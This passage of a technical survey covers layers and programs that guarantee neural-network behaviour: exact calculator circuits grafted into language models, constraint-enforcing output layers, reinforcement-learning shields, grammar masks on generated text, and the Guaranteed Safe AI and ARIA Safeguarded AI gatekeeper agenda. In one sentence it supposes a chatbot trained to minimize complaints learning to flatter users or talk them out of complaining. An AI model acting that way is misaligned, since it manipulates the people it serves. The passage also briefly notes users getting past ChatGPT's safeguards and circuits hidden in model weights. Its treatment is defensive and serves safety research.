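A carry is correct if the error is smaller than the column total's distance to the nearest threshold, which is at least 0.5 because the totals are whole numbers. The paper proves that in float32 the error is below 0.15 for values up to 81. This bound is proportional to the value, so it stays below 0.5 up to about 277. That covers every column in the domain, since the largest total, including the carry, is 269. In bfloat16, the bound is 1.43 at 81, and the proof works only up to 28. Above 28, the evidence for correct carries comes only from measurements, and in Granite about 1 percent of products had a wrong carry. For −348 × 29, Granite returned −9,082 instead of −10,092. A hand calculation gives 40 for the hundreds column of this product, which is only 0.5 above a threshold. Running only the circuit in float32 corrected all five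 of the wrong products that the paper traced. Qwen had no such errors, because its tokens hold single digits, which the circuit reads as bits.

The language model can still spoil the result after the circuit has finished. In one test, Qwen's circuit correctly answered "10+ -8=" with 2, but the model then added a 0, so the reply read 20. All seven wrong replies that the paper traced in Qwen had this error. It happened mostly with bare equations, since a sentence around the calculation gives a clearer sign that the number is complete.

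The model must also be able to use the circuit's answer. The first version of Granite's circuit wrote one digit per token, although Granite normally groups digits. It got 99.4 percent of the 1,200 calculations right, better than the final version. But on 60 word problems from the benchmark GSM8K, the model's score fell from 68 to 37 percent. In 18 of the 19 problems that the model got wrong only after the circuit was added, the circuit's arithmetic was correct. Granite misread the unfamiliar tokens, for example turning a 6 followed by a 4 into 6.4. After a correct 1250, it wrote "Wait, that's wrong". The unmodified Granite made the same mistakes when it received the same digits as separate tokens. Once the circuit grouped digits as Granite does, the score rose to 70 percent.

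## Constructed layers that limit a trained network's output

In the grafted calculators, the language model writes the final text, so it can spoil a correct result by adding a digit. In another kind of hybrid, the constructed layer comes last and corrects any output of the trained network that breaks a stated rule. The final output then follows the rule whatever the trained weights are, though it can still be wrong in other ways. Further training can't break this guarantee as long as the constructed layer stays fixed, but constructed weights can drift if they are trained too.

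### One limit

Suppose that a trained network outputs a list of numbers *f*, and that a·f, a weighted sum of these numbers, must be at most *b*. The last layer computes

y = f − ReLU(a·f − b) × a/|a|²

where |a|² is the sum of the squared weights, a·a. If *f* meets the limit, the ReLU is zero and y = f. If it doesn't, then

a·y = a·f − (a·f − b) × (a·a)/|a|² = b

so the output lands exactly on the limit. The layer moves *f* along the shortest path, so *y* is also the permitted output closest to *f*.

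*HardNet* (Min and Azizan, 2024) gives an example with two outputs, in which the first must be at least *x* times the second and *x* is the network's input. Written as a·f ≤ b, where *f* is the network's output, this limit has a = (−1, x) and b = 0. If x = 1 and the network outputs (3, 5), a·f is 2 and |a|² is 2, so the layer subtracts (−1, 1) and returns (4, 4). If x = 2, the same output becomes (4.4, 2.2), and the first number is exactly twice the second. The limit can change with the input because the layer computes *a* and *b* from the input before it corrects the output, and the same proof holds for each input.

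The proof doesn't depend on how the network produces *f*, so it holds even for random weights. It does assume exact arithmetic, and rounding can leave the result slightly above the limit, so a careful builder would set *b* a little lower than the proof requires.

Gradients can pass through the layer, so the network can train with it in place. But when the layer corrects an output, the result doesn't depend on how far *f* was over the limit. For a network with a single output, the gradient is then zero, which is the problem Saldyt and Kambhampati described for compiled components.

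### Several limits

Enforcing several limits one at a time can fail. Suppose the first output must be at most 4, the second output must not exceed the first, and the network outputs (5, 5). Enforcing the first limit gives (4, 5), which breaks the second limit. Enforcing the second limit then gives (4.5, 4.5), which breaks the first again.

HardNet corrects all the limits together. In this case it needs a change that lowers the first output by 1 and leaves the difference between the two outputs alone, so it subtracts (1, 1) and returns (4, 4). In general, if each row of a matrix A holds the weights for one limit, the layer computes

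y = f − A⁺ ReLU(Af − b), with A⁺ = Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹

Multiplying by A gives Ay = Af − ReLU(Af − b), because AA⁺ is the identity matrix. Every sum that was too large drops to its limit, and the others don't change. The result isn't always the closest permitted output. For example, the layer moves (5, 0) to (4, −1), although (4, 0) is closer and also permitted. Min and Azizan prove that a large enough network with this layer can approximate any continuous function that meets the limits.

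The formula works only if at least one possible output meets all the limits and the limits are independent of one another. There can therefore be no more limits than outputs, although an upper and a lower limit on the same sum count as one. For example, if a single output has upper limits of 3 and 5, the inverse in the formula doesn't exist, and the usual substitute averages the two corrections. An output of 6 is 3 above one limit and 1 above the other, so it drops by 2 to 4, which is still above the limit of 3.

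*CAffNet* (Zhao, Lee and colleagues, 2026) removes this restriction by trying many combinations of limits. For each one, the layer moves *f* to a point where those limits hold exactly. It then discards every point that breaks another limit and keeps the remaining point closest to *f*. With *m* limits there are up to 2ᵐ − 1 combinations. In a test with five outputs, five upper limits and three equations, HardNet's formula broke nearly all the equations, by 0.008 on average, and CAffNet broke none. But CAffNet took 1,298 milliseconds for 1,000 inputs, compared with 1.8 for HardNet. A version that tries fewer combinations took 714 milliseconds and performed equally well.

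### Keeping a vehicle away from obstacles

Safety rules often concern the consequences of an output. For example, a network may output a vehicle's speed, while the rule is that the vehicle must not hit a wall. A model of how the vehicle moves can turn this rule into a limit on the output. If the wall is *d* meters away, the layer can limit the speed toward it to *d* meters per second. At 2 meters from the wall, the vehicle may approach at 2 meters per second, but at 0.5 meters it may approach at only 0.5 meters per second, so it slows down and never reaches the wall. Engineers call this a control barrier function.

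Min and Azizan used such limits for a simulated vehicle that had to reach a target without hitting two obstacles. The cost in the table combines distance from the target with steering effort, so lower is better. The violation figures are totals for a whole drive.

| Controller | Cost | Largest violation | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained without limits | 422 | 157.6 | 0.23 ms |
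| Network trained with a penalty for violations | 480 | 6.9 | 0.22 ms |
| DC3, which corrects outputs in many small steps | 480 | 6.9 | 15.7 ms |
| HardNet | 519 | 0 | 2.7 ms |
| Conventional controller, corrected at every moment | 948 | 0 | 579 ms |

HardNet's cost was about 8 percent higher than that of the network trained with a penalty, which seems a small increase for a guarantee. But a guarantee can raise the cost much more. Zhao and colleagues tested a similar vehicle with more limits than outputs, a case HardNet isn't designed for. HardNet broke 2.6 percent of the limits, no better than training with a penalty. CAffNet broke none, but its cost was nearly twice as high. *Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning* (2026) notes that researchers understand less well how far such layers end up from the best solution, especially when they change the output a lot.

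Limits can also make a network more accurate where it has no training data, because they still apply there. In a simpler test, Min and Azizan trained networks on 50 points between −1.2 and 1.2 and tested them between −2 and 2. The mean squared error was 0.16 with HardNet and 1.85 without limits.

An output can be within the layer's limits and still be useless. When Zhao and colleagues added their layer only after training, the vehicle broke no rule but stopped near an obstacle and never reached its target. The limit also depends on the information available to the layer. If a trained camera system estimates that a wall 1 meter away is 5 meters away, the layer permits a speed of 5 meters per second. Zhao and colleagues warn that their guarantee doesn't ensure that the list of limits is complete or the model of the system is accurate.

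### Curved limits and separate regions

Limits that aren't weighted sums, such as staying outside an ellipse, usually have no formula that corrects the output in one step. *HardNet++* (Goertzen, Alim and colleagues, 2026) replaces each curved limit with a straight one near the current output, corrects the output, and repeats this 500 times. In 100 tests of planning a path around an obstacle, the objective being minimized was on average 1.4 percent higher than for the best plans, and the largest violation was 0.058. With penalties instead of corrections, the figures were 25 percent and 0.21. Under certain conditions, the violation provably shrinks toward zero with more steps. After a fixed number of steps, however, the remaining violation depends on how bad the network's original output was, so no single bound holds for all trained weights.

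Permitted outputs can also form separate regions. For example, a vehicle may pass an obstacle on the left or the right, but not steer for the middle. *ShardNet* (Chung and Kousik, 2026) trains a second network to choose a region, and a fixed layer then moves the output to the closest point in that region. A badly trained second network may choose a region needlessly far from the original output, but it can only choose among permitted regions, so the guarantee still holds.

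The test used a very simple system with only a position and a speed. With a verified set of safe states, the controller broke no rule in 3,000 runs. With an unverified set defined by a trained network, 20 of 3,000 runs broke the safety rule, and 5 reached a state in which no action was permitted. A real controller would need a backup plan for such states.

### Shields

Many networks choose from a list of actions instead of setting numerical values. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues proposed a shield for such networks in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017). The shield is a constructed program that blocks any action that could lead to a violation, even several steps later.

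One example is a 100-liter water tank that must never overflow or run dry. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 liters per second, up to 1 liter per second flows out, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. If a controller opens the valve at 94 liters, the tank could be full by the time the valve can close again. The shield therefore doesn't let the controller open the valve above 93 liters.

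Alshiekh and colleagues compute the shield by solving a game against an opponent who controls the flow of water and may do anything the model of the tank allows. The software works backwards from the forbidden levels and removes every state from which the opponent can force a violation. The shield permits an action if it leads to a remaining state whatever the opponent does. The game has 602 states, and the software computes the shield in under a second.

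The shield can give the network a list of permitted actions, or it can replace the network's choice if it is unsafe. In the second case, the network may never learn to avoid unsafe actions, because the shield always replaces them, so the shield must stay on after training. In a driving simulation, a shielded car learned faster than an unshielded one and never crashed, while the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training. In the video game Seaquest, the shield prevented all violations of two rules about when to surface and didn't change the score.

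The proof shows that a violation can happen only after the environment does something the model excludes. For example, if the valve can actually let in 3 liters per second, opening it at 93 liters could bring the total to 102, and the tank would overflow even though the shield worked as designed.

### Models with probabilities

In many environments no action is completely safe. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Pranger and Könighofer (2026) compute the risk of each action, which is the probability of an eventual safety violation if every later action is as safe as possible. Their shield blocks actions whose risk exceeds a threshold. If all actions exceed it, the shield permits only the least risky ones. In a simulation with slippery ground next to lava, agents with thresholds of 1 and 0.1 percent fell into the lava only a few times. An unshielded agent earned reasonable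 rewards but kept falling in throughout training.

A threshold for single actions doesn't limit the total risk. If each of 100 actions has a 1 percent chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 63 percent. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, instead give the agent a risk budget for the whole run. If the budget is 5 percent and an action has a 2 percent chance of immediate failure, about 3.1 percent is left for the rest of the run if that action doesn't cause failure.

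They also deal with environments whose probabilities nobody knows in advance. If an action has caused no failures in 10 trials, the simplest estimate of its risk is zero, but a 95 percent confidence interval reaches 31 percent. After 1,000 trials without a failure, it reaches only 0.4 percent. In their simulations, shields based on simple estimates often missed the required level of safety after few or moderately many trials. Shields based on the worst case within the intervals met it, but earned lower rewards until there were many trials. With very few trials, no shield could meet the requirement. These tests used only 15 runs for each of three random starts, so the proof is better evidence than the measurements. Its guarantee holds with 95 percent confidence, provided the environment still behaves as it did during the trials.

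Shields are also limited by the size of the environment model. Pranger and Könighofer's tool lists every state individually, so it works only for small environments. They consider building the model the main remaining obstacle for users.

### Masks on generated text

A language model also chooses from a list each time it picks a token, so software can block tokens that would break a grammar, such as the rules of JSON, a common data format. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the usual method, which sets the scores of all blocked tokens to minus infinity before the softmax. Their probability becomes zero, and the other probabilities grow in proportion. Suppose a form requires a number, and the model gives "unknown" a probability of 0.6, "4" a probability of 0.3 and "7" a probability of 0.1. Blocking "unknown" raises the probability of "4" to 0.75 and of "7" to 0.25.

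This guarantee also holds for all trained weights. *GrammarRL* (2026) trains a language model with the mask in place, so the text follows the grammar throughout training. Like the shield for the water tank, the mask has to take later steps into account. *ChopChop* (2025) requires that after every token, the unfinished text still has at least one valid completion. The model must also be able to finish within any length limit, because text cut off at the limit may lack its closing bracket.

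Writing a correct mask is hard, partly because a single token can contain several symbols of the grammar. Even in carefully built systems, *Machine-Checked Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2026) reports errors, including some that let invalid text through and some that blocked valid text. It gives a computer-checked proof for the core of one method and lists the assumptions the proof needs.

A mask helps most when a model's answer is right but its format is wrong. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (2026) studies language models that don't have to write from left to right. One such model's accuracy on a JSON task fell from 63.9 to 22.3 percent, mostly because of invalid output, when it sampled tokens according to their probabilities instead of always taking the most likely one. Enforcing the format restored most of the lost accuracy.

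Masks can also make answers worse. *The Format Tax* (2026) is named after the performance a model loses when it has to follow a format. One cause is that the mask acts on one step at a time. Suppose a model writes letter by letter and would answer "not sure" with probability 0.7, "yes" with 0.2 and "no" with 0.1, but the grammar allows only "yes" and "no". The model starts with "n" 80 percent of the time, and the mask then forces it to finish with "no". The system therefore answers "no" four times as often as "yes", although the model assigns "yes" twice the probability of "no".

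A mask can even block an action the model needs to take. *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) points out that some models call outside tools by writing special tags. If the mask permits only JSON, such a model can't write these tags, so it can't look up the information it needs to fill in the JSON.

A mask can enforce a rule only if a program can tell, from the unfinished text, whether a permitted completion still exists. Many useful rules meet this condition, but they are usually weaker than what the user wants:

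| A mask can guarantee that | It can't guarantee that |
|---|---|
| the reply is valid JSON | the statements in it are true |
| a dose is between 0 and 50 milligrams | the dose is right for the patient |
| a database command only reads data | the user should see the data |
| a cited document is on a given list | the document supports the claim |

*ChopChop* extends masks to some rules about what a text means. But nobody has defined harmful advice precisely enough for a program to check for it this way. Blocking certain words doesn't help much, because the model can express the same advice in other words. A trained classifier could check the text instead, but the mask would then guarantee only that the classifier labels the text harmless. That label can be wrong, as can the unverified set of safe states in Chung and Kousik's test.

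## What a guarantee about one part says about the whole system

Every certificate has conditions. The routing network that Bhattacharjee and colleagues certified picks the right port if it receives a properly encoded address, and a shield prevents an overflow if the water tank behaves as its model allows. Engineers use assume-guarantee reasoning to extend such results to a whole system, which requires showing that the conditions hold.

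### Matching assumptions to guarantees

Take again a system that reads two amounts from a form and adds them. Each part has a contract, which consists of an assumption about its input and a guarantee about its output:

| Part | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Trained reader | the form is legible | it passes on the two numbers on the form |
| Range check | none | both numbers are between 0 and 999,999, or an alarm sounds |
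| Constructed calculator | both numbers are in that range | it returns their exact sum |

The range check guarantees what the calculator assumes, so these two contracts fit together. But nobody can prove the reader's contract, because there is no formal definition of which patterns of ink count as a 7.

The argument needs more care if the parts form a loop. When a language model uses a calculator repeatedly, each result becomes part of the text from which the model reads the next operands. The calculator and the part that reads the operands then depend on each other. Induction avoids this circularity. If the text is correct before a step and both parts satisfy their contracts during that step, the text is still correct afterwards. But after a single failure, the proof no longer covers any later step.

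*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) recommends breaking up proofs in this way, but points out that many trained parts have no formal specification. It suggests starting from a requirement for the whole system. For example, one can define a collision for a self-driving car without defining what it means to recognize a pedestrian.

Working backwards from such a requirement can produce a fairly simple contract. For example, the layer that limits a vehicle's speed toward a wall to *d* meters per second at a distance of *d* meters is safe as long as the camera system doesn't overestimate the distance. If the camera system never overestimates by more than half a meter, the layer can stay safe by subtracting half a meter from every estimate. With the wall 2 meters away, the estimate is then at most 2.5 meters and the permitted speed at most 2 meters per second.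 The camera system can be wrong about everything else, including what kind of obstacle it sees. There is still no proof that the camera system meets this contract, but engineers know which error to test for.

### An exact calculator with a 99 percent reader

Suppose that the reader gets both operands right 99 percent of the time and the calculator is exact. One call then gives the right result with a probability of at least 0.99 × 1 = 0.99. (It can be slightly higher, because two misread numbers occasionally have the right sum.) If a task needs 100 calls and the errors are independent, the probability that the reader makes no mistake is

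0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

So almost two thirds of such tasks involve at least one misreading, although the calculator never makes a mistake. The next table compares an exact calculator with one that is right 99 percent of the time:

| Reader's accuracy | 100 calls without error, 99% calculator | 100 calls without error, exact calculator |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 13% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 33% | 90% |
| 99.99% | 36% | 99% |

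With the imperfect calculator, the figure could not exceed 37 percent even if the reader were perfect. An exact calculator removes this limit, but the system still needs a very good reader. *A CPU Inside an LLM* shows how much the interface can matter. In a test of its grafted language models with 3,000 calculations in eight formats, Qwen scored 96.6 percent and Granite 94.1 percent. If the errors were independent, Qwen would get ten calculations in a row right only about 71 percent of the time.

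But errors often aren't independent. If the reader fails on the 1 percent of forms with faint print, and all 100 calls use the same form, then 99 percent of tasks could be free of errors and the rest wrong throughout. Adding up the error rates of the calls gives an upper limit on the chance of any error, whether or not the errors are independent. If a reader is wrong once in 10,000 calls, the limit for 100 calls is 1 percent. For the reader that is right 99 percent of the time, the limit is 100 percent, which guarantees nothing.

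None of these figures apply if someone deliberately chooses inputs that the reader gets wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before releasing it, and that users found ways around its safeguards within a day.

A second reader can catch some errors. Suppose that each reader is wrong in 1 percent of calls and the system stops whenever they disagree. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in one call in 10,000. At most about 1 percent of tasks then contain an undetected error, though about 87 percent stop at least once. But both readers may misread the same smudged digit in the same way. If they share half of their errors, about 39 percent of tasks contain an undetected error.

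### Errors that are easier to find and predict

Using a constructed part for the calculation prevents calculation errors and makes other errors easier to trace. If the system records the operands that the calculator receives, anyone can repeat the addition. If the total is right for those operands but wrong for the form, the part that reads the form must have made the error. A single trained network that both reads and adds may not provide such a record.

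A constructed part can also have known failure points. Bhattacharjee and colleagues made six exact predictions about where their networks would or wouldn't fail before running them, and all six were right. For example, they calculated that the tax network would start to give wrong answers for joint filers at an income of $3,014,600. An engineer can set an alarm to go off well below such a point. With a trained network, the engineer usually has to look for failures by testing, and may miss some.

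This knowledge helps only if it reaches whoever builds the larger system. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore write that a network must ship with "the operating envelope and its guard", meaning the conditions under which the network works and the check that enforces them.

### What missing connections prove

One can sometimes prove that an output doesn't depend on a certain input because no weights connect them. Suppose a network for loan applications receives an income, a debt and a postcode, and computes

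h₁ = ReLU(income − debt)
h₂ = ReLU(debt)
h₃ = ReLU(postcode)
score = 2h₁ − h₂ + 0 × h₃

The only path from the postcode to the score goes through a weight of zero, so changing the postcode can't change the score. Software can check this in a large network by looking for paths with only nonzero weights. If there are none between an input and an output, this proves that the input can't affect the output, whatever values the inputs take, and nobody has to understand what the units do. This check works for trained networks too, but gradient descent rarely makes weights exactly zero unless someone forces it to.

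A value that overflows to infinity is a small exception. It can affect the output even through a zero weight, because zero times infinity is "not a number" in computer arithmetic. Overflow can happen in float16, where *A CPU Inside an LLM* had to limit the range of some values to prevent it.

The claim becomes harder to defend when trained parts run in parallel inside one model. All weights between the grafted calculator's dimensions and the language model's are zero, but the two still affect each other because normalization divides both by the root mean square of the whole vector. If the language model's part is (6, 8), it becomes (1.2, 1.6) when the calculator's part is (0, 0), but (0.85, 1.13) when the calculator's part is (10, 0).

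Independence therefore has to give way to a limit on the disturbance. If ρ is the sum of the circuit's squared entries divided by the sum of the language model's, normalization changes the language model's part by a fraction of

1 − 1/√(1 + ρ), which is at most ρ/2

In the example, ρ is 1 and the change is 29 percent. The graft uses such small numbers that the change in Granite's first layer is below 0.025 percent. In one test, the average difference from the original model's predictions was the same whether the added dimensions contained the circuit or nothing. The effect was too small to notice in that test, but a proof that assumed complete independence would have been wrong.

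Softmax connects parts in a similar way, because raising one score lowers every other score's share. If two parts help write the same text, each later receives the other's contribution as input, so a proof that relies on the parts not being connected covers only a single pass through the network.

The error calculation assumes that the two readers make mistakes independently. Readers that run as separate networks with no connections can't influence each other, but they may still make the same mistakes if they learned from the same examples. Similarly, the loan network's score doesn't use the postcode directly, but the postcode can still affect it through income, which differs between neighborhoods. This can happen if a trained part estimates the income and has access to the postcode.

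### Weights or ordinary code

If the rule is known exactly, a system can also run it as ordinary code. A language model would write a request such as "348 * 29", and a verified program would return the product. If the model misread an operand, the result would be wrong, but this is also true of a circuit in the weights. The choice between the two therefore depends on other considerations.

Code is much easier to audit than a network. A reviewer can read a short multiplication routine, but Granite's circuit has over a million nonzero weights spread over many layers. Language models are also better at writing programs than networks, as the game experiments showed. Code is easier to extend too. Most programming languages already include division, whereas *A CPU Inside an LLM* describes an additional circuit for it that was right in all 10,000 tests in float32 but in only 56.1 percent of them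 in bfloat16.

A circuit in the weights can also break when engineers make routine changes to a language model. Storing weights in 8 or 4 bits to save memory ruined the grafted circuit, so it had to stay in a format with more bits, separate from the other weights. Compressing the model doesn't affect an external calculator.

With the circuit, the model doesn't have to stop and wait for another program, but the circuit takes time even when there is nothing to calculate. Granite took 130 milliseconds to read a prompt of 2,048 tokens with the circuit and 96 without it, and Qwen took 434 instead of 291. Calling a program takes time only when there is a calculation, though starting a separate program for every small operation could be slow. A constructed network makes more sense if a system has to apply a rule to thousands of inputs at once on a chip that is already running other networks.

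The case for putting a program in the weights is strongest on a device that can't run anything else, such as the fixed accelerator chips that Bhattacharjee and colleagues mention. *A CPU Inside an LLM* also argues for weights on security grounds, because a model that can run arbitrary code gives attackers more ways to get in. That is a good reason not to give a model a general Python interpreter, but a weaker reason not to give it a calculator that accepts two numbers and an operator. Weights can also hide circuits. To find them, the paper recommends comparing the size of every layer with the official description and looking for unusually sparse or isolated blocks of weights.

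Another reason to keep a rule inside the network is that gradients can flow through it. If the reader is trained together with the calculator, training can use errors in the result to improve the reader, which is impossible if an ordinary program returns only the answer. However, Sheneman's physics experiments showed that equations written directly in PyTorch also pass back gradients, without being compiled. For rules made of yes-or-no steps, the gradient is often zero in either form.

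For a rule with an exact specification, verified code seems the better default unless the hardware or the training method requires weights. Some supporters of formal proofs want to move rules out of trained networks. The talk *Provably Safe AI* describes software that analyzed a network trained to add, then produced a Python program for the same task. The researchers used Dafny, a language for verified programs, to prove that the program adds all numbers correctly. The proof doesn't cover the original network, but the program can run in its place.

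### Rules without a complete specification

Addition has a complete specification, because every pair of numbers has exactly one right sum. Routing has one too, because the routing table and the longest-prefix-match rule determine one port for every address. Most of what people want from a language model has no complete specification.

Dalrymple and colleagues discuss the requirement that a chatbot never give harmful advice. Whether advice causes harm depends on facts about the world. Suggesting aspirin may be fine for one person and dangerous for another who takes blood thinners, even if both ask the same question. One could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but checking this requires a reliable way to find out what a network believes. People also disagree about borderline cases of harm. Similar problems arise with rules against lying and rules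 that require a system to follow instructions.

An easily measured substitute may work until a system optimizes for it. Fewer complaints probably mean less harm in ordinary use, but a chatbot trained to minimize complaints might learn to flatter people or talk them out of complaining. Economists call this Goodhart's law, and it means that a more capable system needs a more accurate specification.

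Parts of honesty can still have precise rules. For example, a program can check that every figure in a summary occurs in the source document. A summary that reports a 10 percent rise in sales in May and omits a 40 percent fall in June would pass this check.

Dalrymple and colleagues also consider formal rules that use trained networks to recognize human concepts. Such a rule might forbid a car from coming within two meters of a pedestrian, with a network identifying the pedestrians. The rule's logic is exact, but the system again depends on a trained network to apply it.

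### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* sets out a general, three-part approach to these problems. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or proves an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't. A shield for a water tank is a small example, and the paper aims to extend the approach to systems such as self-driving cars and medical advisers.

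The approach doesn't require constructed networks. A trained network that nobody understands can propose an action, and the verifier can check it before it is carried out. Nobody then has to prove that the network is correct on all inputs, but the guarantee depends much more on the world model.

As Dalrymple and colleagues describe it, a 2023 proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro extends such proofs to the hardware. Sensors, memory and processors would each come with a proof based on physics, and larger systems would combine these proofs. This is assume-guarantee reasoning with very few assumptions. It addresses a weakness of formally verified systems, which attackers have broken into by interfering with their hardware.

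Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone can't justify high confidence, and compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later reduced the rate to less than 0.4 percent per decade. This history supports calculating risks from a model, but it gives weaker support for proofs of safety, because bridge engineers work with estimates, inspections and generous margins.

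A maintainer of Hypothesis, a widely used software testing library, raises several objections in *Formal Verification is Overrated*. One is that even a small language model has far too many weights for current verification tools. Checking individual proposals largely avoids this problem. Another is that using a world model only shifts the problem to showing that the world model matches reality.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least states them openly. They also want the model to include its own uncertainty. If it is wrong with a probability of at most ε in each step, a system that is provably safe for *n* steps is safe in reality with a probability of at least

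(1 − ε)ⁿ

This is the same formula as for the reader. With ε = 0.001 and 1,000 steps, the guaranteed probability is only 37 percent, so long-term guarantees need an extremely accurate model. They also require knowing ε, which is hard to estimate for situations that have never occurred.

No model predicts people's behavior well, so one suggestion is to prove that a system is safe for a whole range of behaviors. A proof for a car might cover every pedestrian stepping in any direction at up to 2 meters per second. This is much safer than relying on a prediction, but a car that prepares for every possible movement might hardly move in a crowd.

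Their most ambitious reply is that an AI system capable of carrying out complicated, dangerous plans would itself show that accurate world models are possible. This doesn't quite follow, because a system only needs to predict the results of one plan well enough for it to work in order to cause harm, while a safety proof has to exclude every harmful plan, including those nobody has thought of.

The disagreement is easiest to see with machines that make DNA. *Formal Verification is Overrated* criticizes Tegmark and Omohundro for wanting such machines to prove that their products are safe for humans, which would take biological knowledge that nobody has. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that even a perfect theory of physics wouldn't reveal whether a molecule is toxic, because that also depends on facts about human cells. They take a narrower example from Tegmark and Omohundro, a machine that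 provably can't make certain pathogens. If this means checking sequences against a fixed list, the specification is about as precise as a routing table, but it would miss any dangerous sequence that isn't on the list.

*Formal Verification is Overrated* supports using AI to write verified software, but doubts that such software can replace machine learning where learning works best. Any learned systems that remain would still need other safety methods.

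### Where the programme stands in 2026

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder, has supported this approach since 2024 through its Safeguarded AI programme, whose first director was Dalrymple. The organizers originally planned to show that advanced AI could work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. They hoped this would build agreement to use powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper" that checks its actions.

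In November 2025, ARIA dropped the part of the programme meant to develop specialized AI for this purpose. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI models had improved faster than expected and would probably soon have many of the necessary skills. ARIA moved £18 million from this work to tools for mathematical modeling and proof. The decision supports the view that AI can greatly reduce the work of producing proofs, but it doesn't resolve the objections about world models and specifications.

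In May 2026, Ammann added in the programme's revised plan, *Safeguarded AI*, that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient and will concentrate first on cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading example was a formally verified firewall for connections between power stations, water systems and other infrastructure. Cybersecurity is a more promising place to start than guaranteeing harmless advice, because software can have a precise specification and its environment is largely digital. The plan still lists energy grids and clinical trials as longer-term applications, and the programme runs until the end of 2027.

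Ammann expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust will increasingly depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to examine carefully. Some of these involve choices that no proof can settle, such as how much risk is acceptable and who should decide, so the programme is also funding research on how the people affected can take part in them.

Anyone who relies on a proof also needs to know that it applies to the system they are using. A cryptographic fingerprint can show that a downloaded file contains the certified weights. But someone who uses a model over the internet can't tell from a published fingerprint which weights the company's server is running.
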